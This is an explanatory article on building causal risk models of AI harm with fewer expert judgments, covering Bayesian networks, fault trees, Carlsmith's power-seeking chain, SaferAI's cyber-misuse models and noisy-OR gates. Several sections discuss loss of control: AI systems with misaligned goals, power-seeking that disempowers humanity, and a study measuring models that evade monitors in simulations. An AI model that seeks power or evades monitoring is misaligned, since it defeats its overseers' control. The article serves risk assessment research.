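# Reducing the number of expert judgments in quantitative causal models of AI risk

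## Causal risk models and the number of probabilities they need

A causal risk model describes how a harm could occur and how likely it is. The modeller lists the causes, draws arrows to show which causes affect which others, and assigns probabilities to the resulting diagram. Nuclear engineers have assessed reactors roughly this way since the 1970s, and a small group of researchers now does the same for advanced AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks that belong together: tracing the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. Every added cause multiplies the number of probabilities the model needs, and where data are scarce, as they are for AI, experts have to supply most of them. Medicine, aviation, software engineering and other fields faced this problem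 earlier and found ways to ask experts for fewer judgments.

### Graphs, tables and joint probabilities

Many such models are Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in a 1988 book. A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of conditional probability tables. In the graph, each variable is a node, and arrows connect the nodes without forming a loop. Each arrow runs from a parent variable to its child. Every variable has its own table, with a row for each combination of its parents' states. The row gives the probabilities of the variable's own states under that combination. A variable without parents has a single row.

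A simple example has three yes/no variables: whether an AI system is highly capable, whether its operator monitors it, and whether it causes an incident within a year. The numbers here are invented. Half of all systems are highly capable. Operators are more likely to monitor a system because it is highly capable, so an arrow runs from capability to monitoring. They monitor 90% of the highly capable systems and 10% of the others. Capability and monitoring both have arrows to the incident, so the incident's probability table has four rows, one for each combination of capability and monitoring.

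| Highly capable | Monitored | Probability of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2% |
| yes | no | 4% |
| no | yes | 0.1% |
| no | no | 0.2% |

The probability of any complete state of affairs, which statisticians call a joint probability, comes from multiplying one entry from each table. A system that is highly capable, monitored and involved in an incident has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.009. In general, for variables $X_1$ to $X_n$,

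$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } X_i).$$

The overall chance of an incident is the sum of the joint probabilities of all the cases that contain one. Leonelli (2024), in *bnRep*, a collection of more than 200 published networks, names two practical benefits of writing each joint probability as a product. It reduces the number of parameters, the numbers somebody has to supply before the model can run, and it lets experts think about one local relationship at a time.

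The reduction in parameters comes entirely from missing arrows. The small network above has an arrow between every pair of variables, so its tables need 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 parameters. Listing the probabilities of the eight possible cases also takes seven, because the eighth follows from the others.

### What makes an arrow causal

In the table, monitoring halves the risk for both highly capable and less capable systems. But to someone who had only the records of this imaginary industry, monitoring would appear to triple the risk. Nine in ten monitored systems are highly capable, so the incident rate among monitored systems is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or 1.81%, compared with 0.58% among unmonitored systems.

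A safety team wants to know what would happen if it imposed monitoring. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) gives the standard rule for computing an intervention, which is to delete the arrows that lead into the variable, fix the variable at the chosen value, and leave every other table unchanged. With monitoring imposed on everybody, the incident rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 1.05%, and with monitoring forbidden it is 2.1%. Pearl writes the 1.05% as P(incident | do(monitored)) to distinguish it from the 1.81% incident rate among systems observed to be monitored.

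*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) treats arrows as causal if the results of this operation match what intervening in the real system would do. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that an ordinary Bayesian network need not meet this condition. If the arrow from monitoring to the incident in the example is reversed and the tables are recomputed, the network still reproduces every observed frequency, so no amount of the same data would reveal the mistake. But cutting the arrows into monitoring now leaves the probability of an incident unchanged, so the model wrongly predicts that monitoring has no effect.

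This affects how to word a question to an expert. If the model will be used to compare safeguards, the expert has to judge what a set of conditions would cause, which may differ considerably from what usually accompanies those conditions.

### Counting the parameters of one table

Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the count for a single table. If the parents have $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ states and the child has $s_c$, the table needs

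$$N = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n \times (s_c - 1)$$

parameters. The product is the number of rows. The subtraction is there because the probabilities in a row add up to one, so the last of them comes free.

| Number of parents | All variables yes/no | All variables with three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 54 |
| 4 | 16 | 162 |
| 5 | 32 | 486 |
| 6 | 64 | 1,458 |
| 7 | 128 | 4,374 |
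| 8 | 256 | 13,122 |
| 9 | 512 | 39,366 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 118,098 |

Each further yes/no parent doubles the table. Using finer levels enlarges it less than adding parents does, but the increase is still considerable. Das, in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, considers a model of a small company's efficiency with three parents (staff morale, staff training and managerial expertise), each on a five-level scale. The table has 125 rows and, with a five-level child, needs 500 parameters.

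For AI, consider a table for a loss-of-control incident, where loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits set by its operators, at any scale from one unauthorised action to a lasting inability to stop it. The child is whether such an incident happens in a given deployment. It has five parents:

- misaligned goal: the system pursues an aim its operators did not intend (yes or no)
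- dangerous capability (low, medium or high)
- broad access to tools, accounts or networks (yes or no)
- monitoring fails (yes or no)
- shutdown comes too late (yes or no)

The incident table needs 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 48 parameters. If no arrows run between the causes, their own tables add only six more, for a total of 54, compared with 95 for a plain list of all 96 cases. This reduction requires assuming that the causes are independent, which is a strong assumption because a more capable system may well be harder to monitor. The graph also does not shrink the incident table, which holds 48 of the 54 numbers. This is a toy example, and a serious model would have dozens of variables, several of them with five or more parents.

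### Why data cannot fill the table

With enough records, one can fill in each row of a table by finding the fraction of matching cases in which the outcome occurred. But every row needs its own cases. Suppose that each of the four yes/no causes is present in one deployment in ten, that high capability is present in one in five, and that all five are independent. The row with every cause at its worst, which is the row that matters most, then covers one deployment in 50,000. To observe it a hundred times, somebody would have to follow five million deployments and record all five conditions in each.

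Some fields can come close to this. Drury and colleagues test their methods on a network of cardiovascular risk whose builders had 205,087 usable health records. There is no comparable dataset for AI risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that the catastrophes these models describe have not happened and that near-misses are poorly documented. Existing incident records often show that something happened, but not which tools or capabilities the AI system used or how much of the outcome to attribute to it. They also lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate, because nobody lists the deployments in which the same conditions held and nothing went wrong. A misaligned goal is even harder to record, because it may leave no trace until it causes trouble.

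*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an earlier white paper from the same group, is more optimistic. It says that one strength of Bayesian networks is that they do not require a history of catastrophic failures, because researchers can lay out the conditions for a disaster that has never occurred. This is true of the graph, but the probability tables still need numbers, and without that history an expert has to answer 48 questions to supply them.

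Dependence on experts is normal outside data-rich fields. Drury and colleagues cite figures from two reviews of published networks. In environmental risk assessment, 59 of the 69 models that gave a source for their parameters used expert judgment, 18 of them with no learning from data and 41 in combination with it. Of 44 models of ecosystem services, which are the benefits people get from nature, 13 used experts alone, 23 used both and 8 used only data. These figures count models, not parameters, so a network with one expert-filled table counts the same as a network full of them. *Bayesian Networks in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Kaikkonen, Parviainen and colleagues, 2020), the review behind the first set of figures, also found that a surprisingly large number of studies did not say how they had obtained their probabilities. In healthcare, by contrast, *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of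 Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020) found that only 5% of papers took their parameters from knowledge alone and 11% from knowledge and data together. AI risk looks much more like ecology than medicine in its dependence on experts, and it probably depends on them even more than ecology does.

### Why experts struggle with full tables

Even in medicine, data can be too scarce to supply a model's probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1999) describes how a network was built for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. The network had more than 70 variables besides the treatment decision and needed almost 3,000 probabilities. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, so there were too few patient records, and a thorough literature search found hardly anything usable. The probabilities therefore had to come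 from two oncologists. They were asked to imagine a hundred patients with a particular combination of characteristics and say how many would have some further one. They found this demanding if not impossible, because they had never seen anywhere near a hundred such patients.

They had at least seen cancer patients, whereas an expert on AI who has to fill in the row "misaligned goal, high capability, broad access, monitoring fails, shutdown too late" has no cases to recall. Das, drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, says that people in this position imagine how the situation would unfold and judge an outcome to be more probable the more easily it comes to mind. If experts answer this way, a vivid and often-told story of AI takeover could raise an estimate without adding any evidence. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues similarly say that experts with no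 prior data to calibrate on struggle to give informed judgments.

Some rows are not only unfamiliar but hard to make sense of. Das gives the example of a company with untrained staff, incompetent managers and very high morale. An expert would have to revise their whole picture of how companies work before estimating anything, and Das expects this to confuse them. The loss-of-control table has similar rows. For example, it requires a probability that shutdown comes too late for a system with low capability, narrow access and no misaligned goal, although it is unclear what "too late" would mean for such a system.

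Long tables also make it harder for experts to be consistent. Das observes that rows an expert assesses one after another will mostly agree with each other, but boredom and fatigue make it nearly impossible to keep distant rows consistent. Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021), in *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*, describe a real table for household food security with three parents, twelve rows and four outcome categories, which has 36 free parameters. They wanted a median and a 90% interval for each entry, and medians need not add up to one, so they asked each expert about all 48 entries, a total of 144 numbers per person. The loss-of-control table also has 48 entries to ask about, and experts have far less evidence to go on.

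Modelers sometimes simplify a model before elicitation begins to reduce the burden on experts. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) mentions a study of pollinating insects whose designers had planned more than two states for the parent variables but reduced the number so that the experts could finish in time. Such a reduction is also an approximation, and nobody measures its effect on the results.

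### Three ways to ask for less

Modellers can reduce the number of probabilities they need by making assumptions about the model's structure. If they assume that broad access makes no difference once the other four causes are known, they can remove its arrow, which cuts the table from 48 parameters to 24. Other assumptions group causes together or have each cause act through its own mechanism. Better answers from experts cannot correct any error these assumptions introduce. Without the arrow, for example, the model gives the outcome the same probability under broad and narrow access.

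Another way to reduce the number of judgments is to calculate some rows from others. The experts fill in a few anchor rows, perhaps one with every cause absent and one with every cause at its worst, and a formula supplies the remaining 46. The table stays the same size, and the error is mainly in the rows that no expert assessed. Drury and colleagues distinguish these quantitative methods from structural ones and recommend combining the two in many cases.

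The modeller can also keep all the questions and reduce the expert time each one takes, by accepting rough answers or asking fewer people. Van der Gaag and colleagues had their oncologists mark a scale labelled with both words and percentages, and collected 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, intending to refine the influential ones later. At that rate, the 48 loss-of-control parameters would take less than twenty minutes, not counting preparation. UK government guidance cited by Drury and colleagues also favours quick first estimates to identify the quantities that deserve a formal, costly expert panel. The error this approach introduces is noise or bias in the individual answers, and the form of the table does not change.

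To compare such methods, one needs a measure of how far a reduced table departs from the full one. Drury and colleagues use total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. To compute it, take the absolute difference for each outcome, add these up and halve the sum. For a yes/no child this is just the gap between the two probabilities of "yes". For one row of the loss-of-control table:

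| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Reduced table | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The distance is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08. Drury and colleagues add up the distances over all the rows of a table, so the score for a 24-row table must be divided by 24 to get the average error per row. The calculation needs a full table for comparison. Nobody has one for AI risk, so the measured errors come from tables in medicine, ecology and similar fields.

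The measure can also hide large relative errors in the probabilities of rare disasters. If a reduced table gives 0.001 where the full table has 0.011, the distance is 0.01, the same as if it gave 0.50 instead of 0.51. But the first error understates the risk by a factor of 11. Drury and colleagues chose the measure partly for its low sensitivity to extreme probabilities, because experts cannot state those accurately and many entries in their test network are close to 0 or 1. That choice is reasonable for a health model, but reports on a model of catastrophe should give the ratio between the two probabilities as well as the distance.

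## Event chains and logic gates

Experts don't need to fill in a conditional probability table if the harm occurs exactly when all of its causes are present, or exactly when at least one of them is. Logic determines every row in these cases, so experts only have to supply the probabilities of the causes themselves. Nuclear engineers built risk models on this assumption half a century ago, and two of the best-known numerical models of AI risk also rely on it.

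### Trees from nuclear safety

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated how often a commercial reactor would melt down. The team, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, had almost no accidents to count, so it used two kinds of diagram to estimate the frequency of an accident from records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail.

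An event tree starts with a failure and traces what could happen next. The study's textbook example starts with a broken cooling pipe, followed by four yes/no questions in order: whether there is electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the filters remove radioactive material from the air, and whether the containment building holds. These give 16 paths, but the later systems cannot work without power, so the eight paths without it merge into one, leaving nine. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each judged given what has already happened on that path.

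A fault tree works backward from a failure, such as "emergency cooling fails", to the events that could cause it, and joins those events with logic gates. An AND gate requires all of its inputs to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. The Reactor Safety Study used fault trees to estimate the probabilities for the branches of its event trees, and arrived at about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. In 1978, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers.

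A modeller can redraw any fault tree as a Bayesian network. Each basic event becomes a variable without parents, and each gate becomes a child whose table holds only zeros and ones. With two pumps:

| Pump A fails | Pump B fails | Cooling fails (AND) | Cooling fails (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| no | no | 0 | 0 |

The AND column describes a plant that can run on either pump alone, and the OR column describes a plant that needs both. Experts don't have to estimate any of these entries. If the basic events are independent, a tree with n basic events needs n probabilities, however many gates it has.

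Suppose an incident in the previous section's loss-of-control table happens exactly when all five causes are at their worst. The table's 48 rows then hold 47 zeros and a single 1, which reduces the model's parameters from 54 to the six in the causes' own tables. With the frequencies assumed earlier, the probability of an incident is one in 50,000. But the model now assigns zero probability to an incident with a misaligned, highly capable system that has broad access, as long as monitoring works, and few experts would accept that.

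Independence is not essential to the saving. If a harm requires steps $s_1$ to $s_n$, the probability that all of them succeed is

$$P(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

If every step may depend on all the earlier ones, the table for step $i$ has $2^{i-1}$ rows. Only the row in which every earlier step succeeded matters, because the harm can no longer happen once any step fails. A chain of ten steps therefore needs ten probabilities instead of 1,023. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use this argument for their models of cyber attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They note that a network simplified this way can give the probability that the whole attack succeeds, but not, for example, the probability that one step succeeded given that another did.

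### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known chain of this kind for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability conditional on the earlier ones, with 2070 as the deadline.

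| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
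| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Six numbers thus give an estimate of about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that the estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%, is enough to double the original estimate. Readers who now consider the first premise certain and change nothing else get 7.9%.

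The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, but the layout is still useful because two people who disagree about the overall estimate can find the premise on which they differ. The chain cannot represent a catastrophe that bypasses one of its premises, such as one that people deliberately cause with AI.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The cyber models come from SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, which published them in December 2025. They estimate uplift, the increase in a risk, or in one step's chance of success, that comes from using AI. The nine scenarios range from amateurs who send phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected annual harm is a product of four factors:

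$$\text{harm} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

Murray and colleagues also model the probability of success as a chain. Its steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving sideways through a network. They include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. They had considered a detailed attack tree, the security equivalent of a fault tree, for a typical network, but judged that it might need an impossible number of expert estimates.

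Some tactics divide further into techniques, which a gate then combines. For two techniques that would work 40% and 50% of the time:

| Gate | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | the attacker needs both | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| OR | either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.70 |
| CHOICE | either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | average of 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.45 |

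The AND and OR results assume that the techniques succeed or fail independently. The CHOICE result assumes that attackers pick each technique equally often. If they don't, someone has to estimate weights for the average. Treating this CHOICE as an OR would overstate the step's probability of success by more than half. The example of a CHOICE in SaferAI's companion paper is a data thief who could use either a hidden network channel or an insider with a USB stick, but would risk exposure by using both.

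*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) also gives general formulas for the gates. Its formula for an AND gate is $\prod_j p_j^{x_j}$, where $x_j$ is 1 if step $j$ has occurred and 0 otherwise. When no step has occurred, every factor equals 1, so the formula gives a success probability of 1 when it should give 0. The cyber models don't have this problem because they just multiply the probabilities of the required steps.

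The model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms shows the whole calculation. These are the estimates for attackers without useful AI:

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 30% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 21% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 17.9% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 11.6% |
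| Collecting data | 90% | 10.4% |
| Keeping remote control | 90% | 9.4% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 8.0% |
| Encrypting the victim's files | 80% | 6.4% |

Scouting for targets and preparing tools each have a probability of 100%, so they don't change the result. The calculation also uses 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group per year, and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack. Most of that damage is the cost of recovery. The rest is the ransom, which averages $165,000 when the roughly 70% of victims who pay nothing are included. Multiplying all the factors gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million of harm a year.

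Each factor also has a range, and simulation combines these into a range for the total. The computer fits a probability distribution to each estimate, then runs a loop that draws one value for every factor and multiplies the values, many thousands of times. Each pass uses a single expert's answers, so that one person's optimism or pessimism affects all the factors together. Murray and colleagues use only this loop, so all the spread comes from uncertainty about the factors. A second loop inside it would add random variation from year to year, in which 128 expected attacks might turn out to be 110 or 140. For the ransomware scenario with the best AI of October 2025, the total runs from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, a ratio of about 200.

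In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at that level raised the estimated harm, most of all for amateur phishing. An AI able to solve every task on the two reference benchmarks raised it further. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. Among the attack steps, AI tended to help most with initial access, running code and the final damage, though this also varied a lot.

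When a model calculates harm as a product of factors, it is easy to attribute a rise in harm to each factor, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If AI doubled the number of actors and quadrupled their chance of success, harm would rise eightfold. On a log scale, one third of that rise (log 2 / log 8) would come from the number of actors and two thirds from the chance of success.

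The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large firms, where AI seemed to reduce the harm. This result probably reflects how the estimates were made more than any effect of AI. Language models replaced human experts in eight of the nine scenarios, and Murray and colleagues observed that the models often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the long upper tail of a skewed quantity lowers its mean, even when the best guess stays the same. In the one scenario that people also assessed, their estimates of uplift were much higher than the models', in some cases more than ten times as high. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

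### A product that is not a probability

Multiplication also appears in a recent measure of loss of control. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 frontier models on 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. They average the scores into three factors, misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E), and multiply these:

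$$\text{LoC} = M \times C \times E.$$

The score follows the logic of an AND gate, since a system poses limited danger if it has a bad motive but little capability, or if it cannot escape monitoring. Scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. Huang and colleagues then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure when a model both achieved a harmful objective and evaded the monitor. The correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84 across models, while the correlation across individual model-scenario pairs was 0.57.

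A score of 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of losing control. The motive factor averages measures such as how often a model prefers an AI to an equally competent human and how soon it gives up a correct answer under pressure. The capability factor includes accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous materials, and 60% accuracy on those questions does not mean a 60% chance of causing harm. None of the three factors is the probability of an event in some deployment, and none is conditional on the others, so the chain rule does not apply to their product.

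The simulations support this. The model Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases, nearly twice the highest LoC score that any model received. The correlation cannot show whether the score is a probability, because it ignores scale. If harder tests halved every model's capability score, every LoC score would halve too, and the correlation would still be 0.84. The score is therefore some evidence about which models deserve closer attention. Anyone who needs a probability for a causal model would have to start from something else, such as the failure rates, and then judge how closely the simulations resemble real use.

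### How errors pass through a chain

Even when every factor is a genuine probability, multiplication compounds errors. If an expert overestimates each of six steps by 20%, the product is too high by a factor of $1.2^6$, or about three. The effect is slightly smaller when a step is nearly certain, because its probability can't exceed 100%. Raising each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by 20%, up to a maximum of 100%, increases the total from 5.1% to 13.5%. If each step is instead too high or too low by a factor of 1.2 at random, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. The threefold error arises when all the errors are in the same direction, which may happen if one person makes every estimate or one mistaken belief affects them all.

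Missing routes have a more predictable effect. If all the other numbers are right, leaving routes out makes the total a lower bound. Modellers often account for missing routes by adding a leak probability to a gate, which is the chance that the effect occurs through causes the model leaves out. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their gates should have one but set it to zero for simplicity. The relative error is larger when the total is small. Suppose unlisted routes have an independent 1% chance of causing the harm. A total of 20% should then be 20.8%, a small difference, but a total of 0.1% should be 1.1%, eleven times as much. Long chains tend to produce small totals, so omitting the leak tends to distort their results most.

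The models leave out some routes on purpose. The ransomware model covers only attackers who break in through a flaw in public-facing software, which accounts for roughly 29% of ransomware cases, and it reduces the number of groups to match. Its $102 million figure includes only the harm from those cases, and even all nine scenarios together do not add up to total cyber risk.

Others disappear because of the AND gate. An attacker who copies a firm's data but fails to encrypt its files can still demand money, and Murray and colleagues mention a well-known ransomware group that increasingly relies on stolen data alone. In the table above, 8.0% of attempts get as far as copying the data, and a fifth of those then fail at encryption. The model assigns no damage to these attacks, which number about 32 a year, compared with 128 full successes.

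Adding alternative routes back in requires care when they share steps. Suppose two routes both begin with the same break-in, which works half the time, and each then succeeds 40% of the time. Each route has a probability of 0.2, and combining these totals with an OR gate gives 0.36. This is too high, because one failed break-in blocks both routes. The correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32. According to the method paper, shared steps should therefore be calculated once, before the routes are combined.

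Other simplifications push SaferAI's totals upward, so the totals are not strict lower bounds. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's dangerous capabilities and that defenders do not respond with better defences. An analyst who reports a total as "at least" some amount also has to justify those assumptions.

### The many-stages objection

Critics of long chains argue that they bias estimates downward, even when people choose the numbers carefully. A standard example comes from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump, the eventual nominee, a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming six stages with a 50% chance of surviving each. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later called this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. People forget to update on the success of earlier stages, hesitate to give any stage a probability close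 to 100%, and overlook ways of reaching the end that skip a stage. As a result, nearly any outcome looks unlikely once they divide it into enough stages. Critics have made the same complaint about Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

The usual reply is that the chain rule is exact, so dividing an event into more stages cannot change its probability if each number is conditional on all the earlier stages. Ignoring that condition can cause a large error. In an invented example, half of all attacking groups are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the other half are unskilled and succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate across all groups is 50% at each step, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a group that has passed the first step is probably skilled, so the conditional probability is 82% for the second step, 89% for the third, and about 90% for the rest. Multiplying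 these by the 50% for the first step gives 26.6%, which is seventeen times as high and still takes only six numbers.

The reply is mathematically correct, but it leaves the experts with a harder task. To judge the last stage, they have to imagine that several events they may think unlikely have all happened, and then revise their other beliefs to fit. SaferAI asks its experts for less, since they condition each step only on the one before. Murray and colleagues treat this as equivalent for calculating the total. It is equivalent if a step can succeed only after all the earlier ones have, but they also note that real attackers may use the tactics in a different order or repeat them. If the steps in the invented example could succeed in any order, conditioning only on the previous one would give 18.5%, which removes most but not all of the bias.

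For ransomware, a rough count based on records that SaferAI collected suggests three to four successful attacks per criminal per year, or 30 to 40 for a group of ten, whereas the chain gives 12.8. Part of the gap comes from the number of attempts, which SaferAI set at 200 instead of the 350 implied by the count, because a group of ten could hardly manage more. The rest comes from the step probabilities, which multiply to 6.4%, compared with the 10% used in the count. The critics would predict a gap in this direction, but the victim counts are too rough to prove them right. A second check showed closer agreement. Scaled up to all ransomware groups, the model implies about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with a reported $813 million for 2024.

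Nobody can make such a comparison for an existential catastrophe, but a modeller can ask experts to estimate the total directly as well as stage by stage, and to explain any large difference. Keeping the chain short also helps. The method paper advises against splitting a step when choosing the parts would introduce more error than letting experts judge the whole, since an expert estimating whether a state agency will get into a network can allow for ways in that no list of techniques includes.

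## Noisy-OR, noisy-AND and leak probabilities

An ordinary logic gate fills a table with zeros and ones, which is too strict for most AI harms. For example, a system with a misaligned goal may or may not cause an incident, even if nobody monitors it. Noisy gates keep the logic but give each cause a chance of making no difference. Experts then supply about one number per cause, plus one more to set the overall level. The loss-of-control table then needs 7 numbers instead of 48.

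Noisy-OR suits causes that can each produce the harm alone, and noisy-AND suits causes that can produce it only together. Both require the same number of judgments for a given probability table, so choosing between them saves no expert time. But the choice can make the most important probabilities several times higher or lower.

### Causes that can act alone

*Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* (Takikawa, 2013) traces noisy-OR to a 1961 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks also describes it. *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model* (2013) describes noisy-OR as an OR gate with unreliable wiring. Each cause sends a signal down its own wire, which may fail, and the effect occurs if at least one signal gets through.

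The formula follows from this picture. Suppose that cause $i$, when present, produces the effect with probability $p_i$, so its line fails with probability $1 - p_i$. The effect stays absent only if the lines of all the present causes fail. If they fail independently, these probabilities multiply, and

$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - \prod_{i \text{ present}} (1 - p_i).$$

As an invented example, suppose a misaligned goal alone would cause an incident in 20% of deployments, a malicious user alone in 30% and a badly worded instruction alone in 10%. Under noisy-OR, the probability of an incident when all three are present is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 49.6%. These three numbers are enough to fill all eight rows of the conditional probability table, and ten causes would need 10 numbers instead of 1,024.

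The formula assumes independence of causal influence. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) defines this by adding a hidden mechanism for each parent. Each mechanism depends only on its own parent, and the mechanisms are independent of each other given the parents' states. A fixed rule then determines the child's state from the mechanisms' results. In noisy-OR, the child is true if at least one mechanism works.

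The formula still holds if the causes are correlated, for example because malicious users prefer systems with misaligned goals. But it fails if a misaligned goal makes a malicious user more likely to succeed. Drury and colleagues warn that the assumption that causes don't interact in this way is often too strong for what experts believe about complex systems.

Drużdżel's lecture slides *"Canonical" Models* give three conditions for using noisy-OR. Each parent must be able to affect the child when the other parents are absent, the mechanisms must be independent, and any unlisted causes must be independent of the listed ones. The 1993 paper *Parameter adjustment in Bayes networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate* (Díez, 2013) adds that a parent's presence must be able to produce the effect. A patient's age doesn't qualify, because it only modifies the risk from other causes. By this standard,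 noisy-OR is a poor choice for the loss-of-control table, because broad access, failed monitoring and a late shutdown don't start an incident but only make one easier to cause or more severe.

### Unlisted causes and two ways to ask about listed ones

Without a leak probability, the formula above gives the effect a probability of zero whenever all the listed causes are absent. The leak, written $p_0$, acts like one more cause that is always present.

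*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013; first published in 1988) illustrates noisy-OR with a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. One table in the network gives the probability that a tree grows late in the season, which makes it vulnerable to cold. A plant pathologist estimated this probability at 10% with no listed cause, 60% after a warm autumn, 80% after late pruning and 90% after both. Noisy-OR gives 91% for both, using only the other three numbers. With late fertilisation as a third cause, noisy-OR needs four numbers instead of eight, and Henrion found the resulting table almost identical to the pathologist's for most purposes.

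The expert's 60% already includes the 10% background chance, so the calculation has to avoid counting the background twice. There are two ways to ask the question:

- Henrion's question is how likely the effect is if this cause is present and all other *listed* causes are absent.
- Díez's question is how likely the effect is if this cause is present and all other causes, *listed or not*, are absent.

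If $h_i$ is the answer to Henrion's question and $d_i$ the answer to Díez's, then $1 - h_i = (1 - p_0)(1 - d_i)$. The warm autumn has $h = 0.6$ and therefore $d = 1 - 0.4/0.9$, or about 0.56. The table follows from either set of answers:

$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1 - p_0)\prod_{i \text{ present}} (1 - d_i) = 1 - (1 - p_0)\prod_{i \text{ present}} \frac{1 - h_i}{1 - p_0}.$$

Mixing up the two questions only changes 91% to 93% in the orchard example, but it matters more for rare events. Suppose the leak is 1% and an expert answers 2% for each of five causes. The probability with all five present is 5.9% if the expert was answering Henrion's question and 10.5% if the expert was answering Díez's. A modeller who puts Henrion-style answers into Díez's formula counts the background six times and overstates the risk by a factor of 1.8. Putting Díez-style answers into Henrion's formula understates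 the risk by the same factor. It also makes a cause appear to reduce the risk if the leak is larger than the expert's answer for that cause.

Experiments published in 2004 suggest that people answer Díez's question more accurately than Henrion's, at least when the noisy-OR assumptions hold. Díez-style answers also stay valid if the modeller later moves a cause out of the leak and into the model. But test results and incident records fit Henrion's question, because background causes are always present in a real deployment. An AI expert who reasons from such evidence will probably give a Henrion-style answer however the question is worded, so the modeller should ask whether the expert's number includes the effect of background causes before choosing a formula.

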